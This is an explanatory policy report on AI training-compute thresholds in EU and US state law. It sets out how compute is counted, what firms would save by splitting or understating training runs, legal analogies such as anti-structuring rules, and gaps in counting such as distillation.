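# Why large AI firms might evade compute reporting, and what deters them

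## What must AI developers report about training compute?

Compute reporting means telling a public authority that training an AI model has used, or will use, more than a set amount of computation. Since 2023, governments in the United States and the European Union have written such amounts, called compute thresholds, into law. The EU set its threshold at 10^25 arithmetic operations, and California, New York and Illinois each set theirs at 10^26. A company that trains a model above the threshold takes on extra duties, such as publishing a safety plan, assessing the risk of a catastrophe and reporting serious incidents.

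Those duties give a large developer some reason to keep a model under the threshold, or to make it appear to be. The developer could divide the training work into parts that each fall below the threshold (splitting), or understate the total. The strength of this incentive depends on what the laws require, and they require rather little about compute itself. Of these four laws, only the EU's requires a developer to provide a compute figure.

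### How to count the compute in a training run

A language model consists largely of billions of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. A training run is the computation that produces a model or substantially updates it. Most of that computation has traditionally gone into pre-training, in which developers train the model on trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) from a broad body of text. Developers then fine-tune the model on narrower data. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and developers adjust its parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

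Training compute is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. The thresholds discussed here are based on this total, not on chip speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. A modest cluster of chips running for a year can reach the same total as a huge one running for a month.

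For an ordinary language model, engineers estimate pre-training compute with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations each parameter takes part in for every token. About two of these (a multiplication and an addition) happen when the model makes its prediction, and about four more happen when the training software works backwards to find how that parameter should change. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times 4.05 × 10^11 times 1.56 × 10^13 gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is almost four times the EU threshold and a little over a third of the American one.

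The same total can also be calculated from the hardware. Ten thousand chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second and running at 40% of that speed for 100 days, perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes both methods and lists agreement between them as one way to verify a developer's declared figure.

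Neither method is exact. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning and the compute used to generate artificial training data. According to *The role of compute thresholds*, training compute had no agreed measurement standard when the article appeared, and most published estimates covered only the final pre-training run. All four laws also count later stages, though they differ on exactly what to include.

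### Why lawmakers chose compute

A legislature that wants to regulate the most dangerous models cannot measure danger directly, especially before a model exists, so it can use compute as a stand-in. Researchers have found mathematical relationships, called scaling laws, in which a model's error rate falls fairly smoothly as compute, data and parameters grow together. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of basic arithmetic until training compute reached around 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when scores jumped well above chance. Some researchers think such jumps are an artefact of how the tests are scored. Either way, ability has increased with compute.

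Compute is also a practical basis for regulation. A developer can estimate it before training starts, outsiders can in principle check it without seeing the model, and it rises with the cost of training. The most advanced models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, according to *Data on AI Models*, a public database from the research group Epoch AI, so a high threshold exempts universities and small companies.

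The weakness of compute thresholds is that the relationship between compute and ability keeps changing. *The role of compute thresholds* cites research suggesting that better algorithms are worth a doubling of training compute about every nine months. If that rate held for three years, the gain would be sixteenfold, and a model trained with 10^25 FLOP at the end of the period would perform like one that had needed more than 10^26 at the start. Erben and colleagues add that the link between pre-training compute and capability has loosened, partly because newer models gain ability by computing for longer when they answer a question. They would use thresholds only to pick out the ten to twenty most advanced models for scrutiny. On this view, crossing a threshold determines who has to check a model for danger without showing whether it is dangerous.

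### The federal rule that never arrived

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, set the first compute threshold in force anywhere. It told companies developing models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report to the US government on their training activities, the security of the finished model's parameters and the results of safety tests. It also told companies to report large computing clusters. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to collect the reports every quarter. President Trump revoked the order on returning to office in January 2025, and the department never finished the rule.

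Nothing binding appears to have replaced it. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report from November 2026 (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), describes the federal government as still grappling with questions that California has answered in law, and offers the state's experience as evidence for future federal policy. As of December 2026, a developer in the United States does not seem to have to report its training compute to any federal agency. The binding duties come from the European Union and three US states.

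### The four laws in December 2026

| Law | Threshold | Who is covered | What crossing it triggers | Compute figure required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026) | More than 10^25 FLOP | Any provider of such a model within the Act's scope, whatever its revenue | Notice to the Commission within two weeks; model evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | Yes |
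| California SB 53 (since January 2026) | More than 10^26 operations | Developers of such models; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Safety framework, a transparency report for each model, incident reports within 15 days | No |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | More than 10^26 operations | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As in California, plus a disclosure statement; incident reports within 72 hours | No, but the regulator may add requirements |
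| Illinois SB 315 (disclosure from January 2027, framework and audits from 2028) | More than 10^26 operations | As in California | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | No, but the regulator sets the form of the disclosure |

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and so may pose a systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Developers budget for large runs well in advance, so notice can be due before training begins. Erben and colleagues propose that developers give notice when they commit resources to pre-training. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds.

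Keeping a model in-house may not exempt a company either, since the Act can cover models that are never publicly released (Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*). The AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules, has had its full powers only since 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

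California passed the first of three similar state laws, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in the AGORA legislative database). It defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by switching to integer arithmetic. A "large frontier developer" is one that has trained such a model and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York and Illinois copied these definitions almost word for word. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) singles out Illinois's yearly independent audit as the requirement that goes beyond the other two states' laws.

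### Where a developer must state a number

The EU's AI Act requires providers to document training compute in two ways. The notice to the Commission must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which in practice means a compute figure or an estimate. Providers of general-purpose models must also keep technical documentation that covers the computing resources used in training, and give it to the AI Office on request. This second duty begins well below the threshold, though some open-source models are exempt. A provider that kept a model just under the threshold would therefore still have to record how much compute it had used. To hide some of that compute, it would have to leave it out of a document that the regulator can demand.

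None of the three state laws contains anything similar. SB 53 requires a transparency report to include the developer's website and a means of contact, the model's release date, its languages and types of output, and its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Neither list includes training compute. The compute threshold determines whether the law applies, but the developer does that calculation itself, in private. A developer that hid a model's size would therefore break SB 53 by failing to publish the required report, rather than by falsifying a compute filing, which the law does not require.

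New York and Illinois come slightly closer to requiring developers to report compute. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* forbids a large frontier developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact persons. It need not list the company's models or their compute, although the new office that runs the scheme may require further contents and consider further reporting rules. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has a near-identical provision. From 2028, auditors under the Illinois act will also have access to all the material they reasonably need to judge whether a developer has complied. Their review could cover which models are over the threshold, though the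 act does not require them to recompute anything.

California's legislators seem to have noticed the gap. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and to aim for definitions that parties other than the developer can verify.

### Duties on the developer and duties on the model

The duties a company could avoid by hiding a model differ between the United States and Europe.

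Under the state laws, much of the burden applies to the company as a whole. A firm with enough revenue becomes a large frontier developer once it has one frontier model. It must then publish a safety framework, review it every year, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally, by default every three months. In New York and Illinois it must also file its disclosure statement, and in Illinois it must pay for the audit. If such a firm acknowledges one model above 10^26 and conceals a second, it still has all of these duties. For the hidden model, it avoids the transparency report, the duty to report incidents, and whatever testing and safeguards its own framework promises for frontier models. Of these, probably only the testing costs much.

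By contrast, a rich company that has never crossed 10^26 can avoid all of these duties by staying below it. Companies just behind the frontier therefore have the strongest incentive under the state laws to stay below the threshold, while the companies whose models worry legislators most have a much weaker one.

In the EU, nearly all obligations above the compute threshold apply to each model separately. For each one, the provider must submit a notice, evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report its serious incidents and secure it against theft. A provider with five such models can reuse staff and procedures for a sixth, but it must still meet the full set of obligations for that model. On paper, an established developer therefore has more to gain from hiding an additional model in the EU than in California.

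### Who is above the thresholds

By September 2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models that, by its outside estimates, were trained with over 10^25 FLOP. The first was OpenAI's GPT-4. Epoch AI checked releases from the companies known to own enough chips (Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance), then searched public test results for models from lesser-known developers that scored as well as models known to have used that much compute. The count is certainly too low by now. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that observers expected tens of models to pass the EU threshold in the following months.

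There is no comparably authoritative count for 10^26. *The role of compute thresholds* estimates that training compute for leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024, or tenfold in about a year and a half. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so on that trend leading models would have reached 10^26 around 2024 or 2025. Outside analysts estimated that at least one model from early 2025, xAI's Grok 3, exceeded 10^26.

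The leading developers openly acknowledge that the EU's rules for models with systemic risk apply to them. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, which concerns only those models. But they do not disclose how much compute they use for training. Erben and colleagues found that, among companies that had recently released reasoning models, only China's DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its compute.

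## What does a firm save by splitting a training run, and what does it cost?

A firm that hid a large model from regulators would save little money. Filing reports probably costs tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. The duties that follow cost perhaps one or two million dollars per model, for models that cost hundreds of millions to train. Splitting a run across distant sites can easily cost more than that. It also doesn't change the total compute that the law counts, so it saves nothing unless the firm leaves part of the work undeclared.

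These estimates apply to rules that mainly require information and testing. A firm would gain much more by splitting a run if crossing the threshold triggered a long delay or a ban.

### The cost of reporting

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) separates administrative costs, such as producing paperwork, from substantive costs, such as redesigning a product to meet a standard. Telling an authority how much compute a model used is an administrative cost. Testing the model, reducing its risks and guarding it against theft are substantive costs, which are usually larger.

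The US Commerce Department produced what seems to be the only official estimate of the time compute reporting would take. Under its unfinished 2024 rule, companies would have sent a quarterly notice and then had 30 days to answer detailed questions from the department. The department estimated that this would take all the new respondents together 5,000 hours a year (Federal Register, 2024). It thought that between zero and 15 companies were above its thresholds at the time. If 15 companies shared the work equally, each would spend 333 hours a year, about two months' work for one employee.

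The department gave no dollar figure, but *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) lists hourly rates that allow a rough estimate. At $100.61 an hour, the wage that California's economists assumed for lawyers, 333 hours would cost about $34,000. At $395 an hour, Rinehart's market rate for a contract software engineer, they would cost about $132,000.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) told the department that its estimate of 333 hours "vastly underestimates" the work, especially on a quarterly schedule, but offered no figure of its own. Rinehart asked three chatbots to act as a compliance officer, and their estimates ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours for the first year. This is weak evidence, and Rinehart calls all such estimates "heroic". Rinehart also cites a much higher figure, $570,000 to $815,500 a year, which looks like a guess by the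 chief executive of a company that helps shops accept cryptocurrency.

It is possible to put a rough ceiling on the official estimate. If a single developer had to do all 5,000 hours of work, and paid $395 for each of them, the bill would come to just under $2 million a year. (This leaves out any harm from leaks, which CCIA also worried about.)

A firm that evaded reporting would still have to do some of this work. It would need to add up its compute to know whether a model crossed the threshold, and it would want the same numbers for its own budget.

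### The cost of the duties that follow

There seems to be no official estimate of the cost of complying with the EU's final rules on the most capable models. The closest substitute is the *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) by The Future Society, a nonprofit that wanted stricter rules than those then under negotiation. The analysis estimated the cost per model of an extra internal testing team, outside evaluations, and documentation with a quality management system.

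For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, the internal team cost about €483,000, outside evaluations €138,000, and the documentation and quality system €360,000, for a total of about €1.0 million. At 10^26 FLOP, the total rose to about €1.4 million (roughly $1.5 million), mostly because testing took longer and outside evaluators charged more. The internal team was five people on San Francisco salaries, working for four months on the smaller model and a little over five on the larger one.

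The Future Society expressed these costs as 0.42% and 0.07% of the investment needed to build each model. The percentages are low partly because the investment includes the full price of buying the chips, which brings it to almost €2 billion at 10^26 FLOP. A developer that rents chips, or uses them for many models, would spend less on each model, so compliance would be a larger share of the total.

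Some of the assumptions raise the estimate, such as having each developer fail its first outside evaluation and pay for a second. Others lower it, and these seem more important. The Future Society priced a draft article from the European Parliament, not the final Act, and left out the cost of security. Article 55 of the Act requires providers to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*), and guarding a data centre against skilled thieves could cost far more than five salaries.

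There seems to be no official estimate of the cost of complying with the three state laws. The closest is California's estimate for a privacy law, which allowed 120 hours for an ordinary business to complete its first risk assessment, but that is a poor guide to the work of testing a frontier model. The Future Society's figures give a better idea of what a firm could save under the state laws. A firm that reports one frontier model but hides a second would mainly avoid internal testing and outside evaluation of the second, which The Future Society priced at about €1.05 million together.

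Even that saving is doubtful, because large developers test their models for their own reasons anyway. A firm would save the money only if it skipped those tests too.

Time could matter more than salaries, but the four laws need not cause much delay. None of them makes a developer wait for official approval before it trains or releases a model, and a developer can test while training continues. California requires a transparency report before release, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, but the developer only has to publish it.

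But safety work can be expensive if it delays training. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's parameters and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. No threshold required this delay, but if a legal duty to secure a model caused a similar one, €1.4 million would seriously underestimate the cost.

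### How distant chips can train one model

In ordinary training, thousands of chips exchange results after every small step. This requires very fast connections, so developers have traditionally put the chips in one data centre. They often divide the work by giving each group of chips its own copy of the model and a different share of the training data. After each step, the groups combine their results to keep the copies identical.

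Low-communication training lets the groups exchange data less often. Each group trains its copy of the model alone for many steps before the groups combine what they have learned. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that such methods often cut the need to exchange data by a factor of up to 500, which could make ordinary internet connections fast enough.

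With these methods, chips may sit idle while they wait for data from elsewhere. The copies of the model also diverge between exchanges, so the combined model tends to be somewhat worse than if the copies had stayed synchronized. A developer must then do more computing to reach the same quality.

The cost of splitting a run depends mainly on the number and size of the sites. Splitting a run across a few large data centres is already normal, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5 and Google did with Gemini 1.5. They do this because few places can supply enough electricity to one site. In mid-2025 the largest runs drew well over 100 megawatts, enough for about 80,000 households, and Kryś and colleagues cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. The companies have not said how much the extra distance costs them, but they evidently prefer splitting runs to waiting for a single site with enough power.

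The evidence on splitting a run across many small sites comes mostly from startups that pool chips from many contributors over the internet. By July 2025 they had pre-trained models of about 10 billion parameters on chips spread over several continents. These models did worse on standard tests than others of similar size, although Kryś and colleagues note that the developers were trying to show that the method was possible, not to get the best results.

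A much larger model, Covenant-72B, followed in 2026. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) reports that its chips spent 94.5% of their time computing, so waiting for data took up only about 5.5%. That figure leaves out any loss from copies of the model drifting apart. A 72-billion-parameter model also doesn't easily reach the legal thresholds. If its developers had trained it on as many tokens as Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model, training would have taken about 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP, two-thirds of the EU threshold and a fifteenth of the American one.

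For runs that do pass the thresholds, Rahman estimated from simulations that hardware spread across small unregistered sites would cost about $31 million at 10^25 FLOP and $3.8 billion at 10^26 FLOP. Rahman also estimated that training a 10^25 FLOP run this way costs roughly three times as much as training it in one place.

### Why splitting does not lower the total

All four laws add up a model's compute across the stages of training, wherever the chips are. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) quotes Article 51, which applies the EU's threshold to the "cumulative amount of computation". JD Supra's compliance guide, *California SB 53*, describes the American count as cumulative too.

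Suppose a developer needs 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train a model and divides the work equally among four data centres. Each performs 3 × 10^25 FLOP, well under the American threshold, but the model's total is still 1.2 × 10^26, so the developer still has to comply. If the distance between the sites adds 5% to the computing required, the total rises to 1.26 × 10^26, which is even further over the threshold.

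Kryś and colleagues use the term "compute structuring" for dividing a run among several cloud providers to escape oversight. No single provider then sees the whole run, but the developer does because it coordinates the work, and the legal duty to report falls on the developer. It can escape that duty only by leaving some of the compute out of its own count. It could do that just as easily with a run in a single building, which would save the same compliance costs without the overhead of splitting. The only benefit of the extra spending is a lower chance that somebody outside the company notices.

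Splitting would matter more under a rule that measured each site separately. Commerce's 2024 proposal included such a rule alongside the one for models. It would have required owners of computing clusters above a certain speed to report them. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay in policy writer Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, raises the same problem with proposals that data centres check the identity of customers who use more than a set amount of compute. A customer could stay below the limit at each facility by spreading the work over several. The four laws in this comparison do not have this weakness because they set their thresholds for the model.

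### A worked example: a $300 million run

The table below applies these estimates to a hypothetical model above 10^26 FLOP that costs $300 million to train in one place. The 5% overhead is an assumption, since no large developer has published a figure. The tripled cost comes from the estimate for small sites at 10^25 FLOP, and the increase could well be larger at 10^26.

| Item | Cost | Share of the $300 million |
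|---|---|---|
| Reporting alone (333 hours at $395) | $0.13 million | 0.04% |
| Testing, evaluation and documentation (The Future Society, at 10^26 FLOP) | about $1.5 million | 0.5% |
| Splitting across a few large data centres, at 5% overhead | $15 million | 5% |
| Splitting across many small sites, at three times the cost | $600 million extra | 200% |

On these numbers, a firm that split its run to hide it would spend about ten dollars for every dollar it saved if it used a few data centres, and 400 dollars if it used many small sites. If the run lasted 100 days, the total cost of compliance would equal about half a day's spending on training.

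This result holds even if the compliance estimate is far too low. Compliance would have to cost $15 million, ten times the estimate, for a firm to break even on a 5% overhead from splitting the run. For small sites, it would have to cost 400 times the estimate.

This calculation does not fit a developer that already trains across several data centres because no single one has enough power. It pays the overhead of distributed training whether or not it reports the run, so hiding the run would add no computing costs and would save the full $1.5 million or so. The risk of discovery and the penalties that would follow might still deter it, since $1.5 million is little to gain by comparison.

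Writing in autumn 2024, Ball did not "worry terribly" that OpenAI or any other leading company would hide the scale of its training under the market conditions of the time. Ball thought compute thresholds were good enough to get the biggest developers to talk to the government, but expected the thresholds to work badly once they imposed real costs.

### When a threshold brings a delay, a licence or a ban

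Some proposals now under discussion would burden firms much more. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) opposes a pause in AI development but outlines legislation that would slow it. According to the passages quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the government could block both a model's release and its training if the risk to the public were unacceptable. A developer with a significantly more capable model would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve later models.

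Amodei's waiting period depends on what a model can do, not on how much compute went into it, so a firm could not escape it by understating its compute. But legislators could attach a similar wait to a compute threshold, which would greatly change the calculation for the $300 million run. To justify $15 million of overhead to avoid a 60- to 90-day wait, a firm would have to value each day at only about $170,000 to $250,000, compared with $6.7 million to $10 million to justify $600 million. A company with tens of billions of dollars in annual revenue might well value a day that highly if it feared losing its lead.

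It is hard to say how much a delay matters. Lifland's model suggests that the effects can accumulate because AI systems now help build their successors. In the model, delaying every improvement to a model by 60 to 90 days would postpone full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The same model puts the effect of Anthropic's six-week delay at only two or three days, because the company's research continued in the meantime, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Amodei's "very substantial" refers instead to Anthropic's position relative to its rivals. A firm deciding whether to hide a run would probably care more about its own competitive position than about when the whole industry reaches a milestone.

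A firm that needed a licence would have to wait for it and might be refused. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, would let the government block, or at least deter, the deployment of models that carry a serious risk of catastrophe. OpenAI had published a proposal eight days earlier in which the evaluator could not block deployment, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). If nobody can stop a release, a developer has little reason beyond the price to avoid the evaluation.

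Suppose the model in the example would earn $3 billion in profit after its normal training costs. The next table shows when hiding it would be profitable under each type of rule, ignoring penalties and the chance of discovery.

| What crossing the threshold brings | What hiding the run would save | Would $15 million of overhead pay? | Would $600 million pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports and the present duties | About $1.5 million | No | No |
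| A wait of 60 to 90 days | The value of that time | Yes, if a day is worth more than $170,000–250,000 | Yes, if a day is worth more than $6.7–10 million |
| A licence that the government can refuse | $3 billion × the chance of refusal | Yes, if that chance exceeds 0.5% | Yes, if it exceeds 20% |
| A ban | $3 billion | Yes | Yes |

AI may widen the gap between the top row and the others. O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI systems to do much of the work of testing models, writing reports and corresponding with regulators. That would make the present duties cheaper, but it would not shorten a waiting period fixed by law.

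A ban would give a firm the most to gain from evasion, but it would probably also make evasion harder. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines a regime in which governments prohibit training above a set amount of compute, move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track new chips from the factory. It lists distributed training among the developments that could undermine the regime, because a developer might combine many clusters that were each small enough to be legal. Governments could respond by lowering the permitted size, but they would then need more intrusive inspections. None of the four present laws includes this kind of monitoring.

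## When is staying under a threshold lawful, and when is it evasion?

A developer may lawfully keep a model under a compute threshold by training it with less compute. A developer breaks the law if it conceals that the model's total compute, counted as the law requires, is over the threshold. Some practices fall between these two cases because the laws leave certain kinds of compute out of the total or are unclear about whether to count them. The most important is distillation, in which a developer uses a large model to help train a smaller one.

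Tax lawyers have argued over a similar boundary for about a century. Avoidance means legally arranging one's affairs so that a tax does not apply. Evasion, which is a crime, means escaping a tax that does apply, by concealment or false statement. Although avoidance is not a crime, a court may still refuse to let the taxpayer keep the benefit.

### How tax law treats artificial arrangements

The classic American case is *Gregory v. Helvering*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1935. Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held valuable shares in another business. If the company had given her the shares directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend. Instead, she set up a new company, moved the shares into it as part of a supposed corporate reorganization, and dissolved it a few days later. She then received the shares, sold them, and claimed a lower tax bill.

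Gregory hid nothing, and each step fitted the wording of the statute. The Court accepted that taxpayers have a right to reduce their taxes "by means which the law permits". But the new company never had any business to do, so the justices concluded that this was not the kind of reorganization Congress meant to favour. Gregory had to pay the tax, though she had committed no crime.

American courts developed the economic substance doctrine from cases like this one, and Congress wrote it into the tax code in 2010. Where the doctrine is relevant, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from its effect on federal income tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than saving that tax. The EU adopted a comparable general anti-abuse rule for corporate tax in 2016. Member states must ignore an arrangement if one of its main purposes is to gain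 a tax advantage that defeats the purpose of the tax law and it lacks valid commercial reasons that reflect economic reality.

These tax rules don't apply to AI models, but the EU's Court of Justice also recognizes a broader principle against abuse of law. In *Emsland-Stärke* (2000), a German company had collected export subsidies on starch products that it sent to Switzerland and then brought straight back. The Court held that a company can lose such an advantage if it artificially created the formal conditions in order to obtain it and the purpose of the rules was not achieved. The Commission could try the same argument against a developer that artificially split a training run. No court seems to have considered this, and the principle has developed mostly in disputes over subsidies and taxes.

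### Two American rules against splitting

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. Since 1986 a federal statute, 31 U.S.C. 5324, has made it a crime to structure transactions to evade that requirement. A customer who breaks a $50,000 deposit into six smaller ones to avoid the report commits the crime even if the money is honestly earned and no single deposit is large enough to report.

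In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court decided how much such a customer must know to be convicted. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a casino $160,000 and returned with $100,000 in cash. When the casino told him it would have to report a large cash payment, he went from bank to bank buying cashier's checks for less than $10,000 each. The Court overturned his conviction by five votes to four because the statute then punished only "willful" violations, and prosecutors had not had to prove he knew that structuring was illegal. Congress removed the willfulness requirement within months, so prosecutors now have to show only that a person knew about the reporting requirement and structured the transactions to evade it.

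The rule on merger filings works differently. Companies must notify the US antitrust authorities before completing most deals above a certain value, roughly $130 million in 2026. Under 16 CFR 801.90, the authorities disregard any transaction or "device" meant to avoid this duty and look at the substance of the deal. The regulation gives the example of two companies that plan a large joint venture. One sets up a nearly empty subsidiary and sells half of it to the other for a trivial sum, and then both put in their money. Neither step alone would require a filing, but the authorities treat the sequence as creating one large joint venture.

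Suppose three subsidiaries of one AI company each do 4 × 10^25 FLOP of work on the same model, for a total of 1.2 × 10^26. Under a rule like the one for mergers, a regulator would ignore the split and apply the 10^26 threshold to the total. If the rule were like the one for cash, the executives who planned the split would also have committed an offence, provided they knew about the threshold and meant to evade it.

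Both rules depend on proof of purpose, which would be harder to find in AI than in banking. Few people have an innocent reason to make six deposits at six branches in one day. But developers have good engineering reasons to divide a training run, such as a shortage of electricity at any one site, and could often cite them truthfully.

### Does any AI law have an anti-avoidance clause?

None of the four AI laws appears to contain a clause of either kind. The omission was a choice, at least in Europe. Article 13 of the EU's Digital Markets Act, from 2022, forbids large online platforms from splitting up their services to get under its size thresholds. The AI Act, adopted two years later, has no equivalent for training compute. California's SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have let courts look past corporate formalities when related companies had arranged their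 structure to avoid liability, but that provision covered who pays damages and penalties, not how to count compute.

The four laws rely instead on adding up all the compute that went into a model, so a regulator doesn't have to prove why a developer divided its work. But a developer can reduce its total by moving work into a category the law doesn't count.

### What counts toward the EU total

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out the most detailed rules for counting compute. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

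The Commission's general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data that is not public. This is broader than the advice of Erben and colleagues, who would by default have counted only the compute that directly updates a model's parameters. A developer that builds a model from existing parameters, or merges several models, must also add the compute that went into those parameters. Every operation counts equally, whatever its numerical precision.

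Providers need not count the compute used for safety testing, exploratory research or failed experiments. They may also leave out the compute used to train "auxiliary" models, such as the reward models that score another model's answers during reinforcement learning. Most importantly, they need not count the compute used to train a "parent" model that they use for distillation.

For example, suppose a developer trains a large model (the teacher) with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. It then trains a smaller model (the student) with 50 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Five trillion of the student's tokens are private text that the teacher generated. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so producing this text adds 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The student's total is 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU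 threshold, because the teacher's own training doesn't count.

But the developer must also count the compute used to generate synthetic data that it discards. If the teacher model generated ten trillion tokens and the developer kept only the best half, generating all ten trillion would add 8 × 10^24 FLOP and bring the student model's total to 1.25 × 10^25.

The European Commission treats a model as the same model from the start of its large pre-training run. Compute used for any later development by the provider, or on its behalf, counts towards the same total, so a provider can't reset the count by releasing an update under a new name. A provider that expects to stay under the threshold must keep monitoring its compute in case later work takes the model over it.

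Different rules apply when an unrelated company modifies the model. As a rough guide, that company becomes the provider of a new model only if it uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the modification would have to use more than 10^25 FLOP.

Providers also have some room for honest error, because their estimate need only be accurate, in their best judgement, to within 30%. A careful developer could therefore estimate 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that really used 10^25. But a developer that knows the correct figure may not subtract 30% from it.

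These rules still seem to be current. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes guidelines on general-purpose models that match the 2025 text, although it gives them two different dates in 2026, which might suggest a revision. Its summary of the EU's 2026 amendments to the AI Act includes no change to the compute threshold.

### What counts toward California's total

SB 53 has a much shorter rule. It counts the compute from the original training run and from "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer makes to an earlier model. If a company pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and later adds 2 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning, the model becomes a frontier model.

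This closed a loophole in SB 1047, which would have counted fine-tuning only when the original model was already over the threshold. But the new definition doesn't mention synthetic data, distillation or reward models, and it doesn't define a "material" modification. It also gives no method for estimating the total and no margin of error.

### Gaps in the count, and proposals to close them

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four techniques that can make a model more capable without taking it over a threshold. It covers Biden's executive order, the EU AI Act and SB 1047, and later rules have closed some of the gaps it identifies.

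Under Biden's order, a developer could have trained a model to just below the 10^26 FLOP threshold, then continued training it and called the rest fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed counting fine-tuning only once it exceeded 15% of the original training compute. They did not want to count every small adjustment, since a popular open model can have tens of thousands of modified versions. In the scaling data they used, a model's error is roughly proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.15. Reducing the error by 2%, the smallest change they considered statistically reliable, therefore takes 0.98^(−1/0.15), or about 1.144, times as much compute. They rounded the 14.4% increase up to 15%.

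Reinforcement learning makes that cut-off look too high. In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI and members of Google DeepMind's policy team compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably made by training GPT-4o further in reasoning. GPT-4o scored 48% on a test of difficult science questions, and o1 scored 77%. Epoch AI estimates that the extra training took less than 10% of the compute used for pre-training, so a 15% rule would have missed it. The EU and California avoid this problem by setting no minimum for a developer's own fine-tuning. Even so, simply adding up compute gives this training little weight compared with its effect on the model's abilities.

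Developers can still use distillation to stay under a threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos estimated that distillation and related methods could reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability by up to a factor of ten. They suggested that legislators either regulate a student model whenever its teacher model is over the threshold, or lower the threshold tenfold for models trained this way, to 10^25 FLOP in the United States and 10^24 FLOP in the EU.

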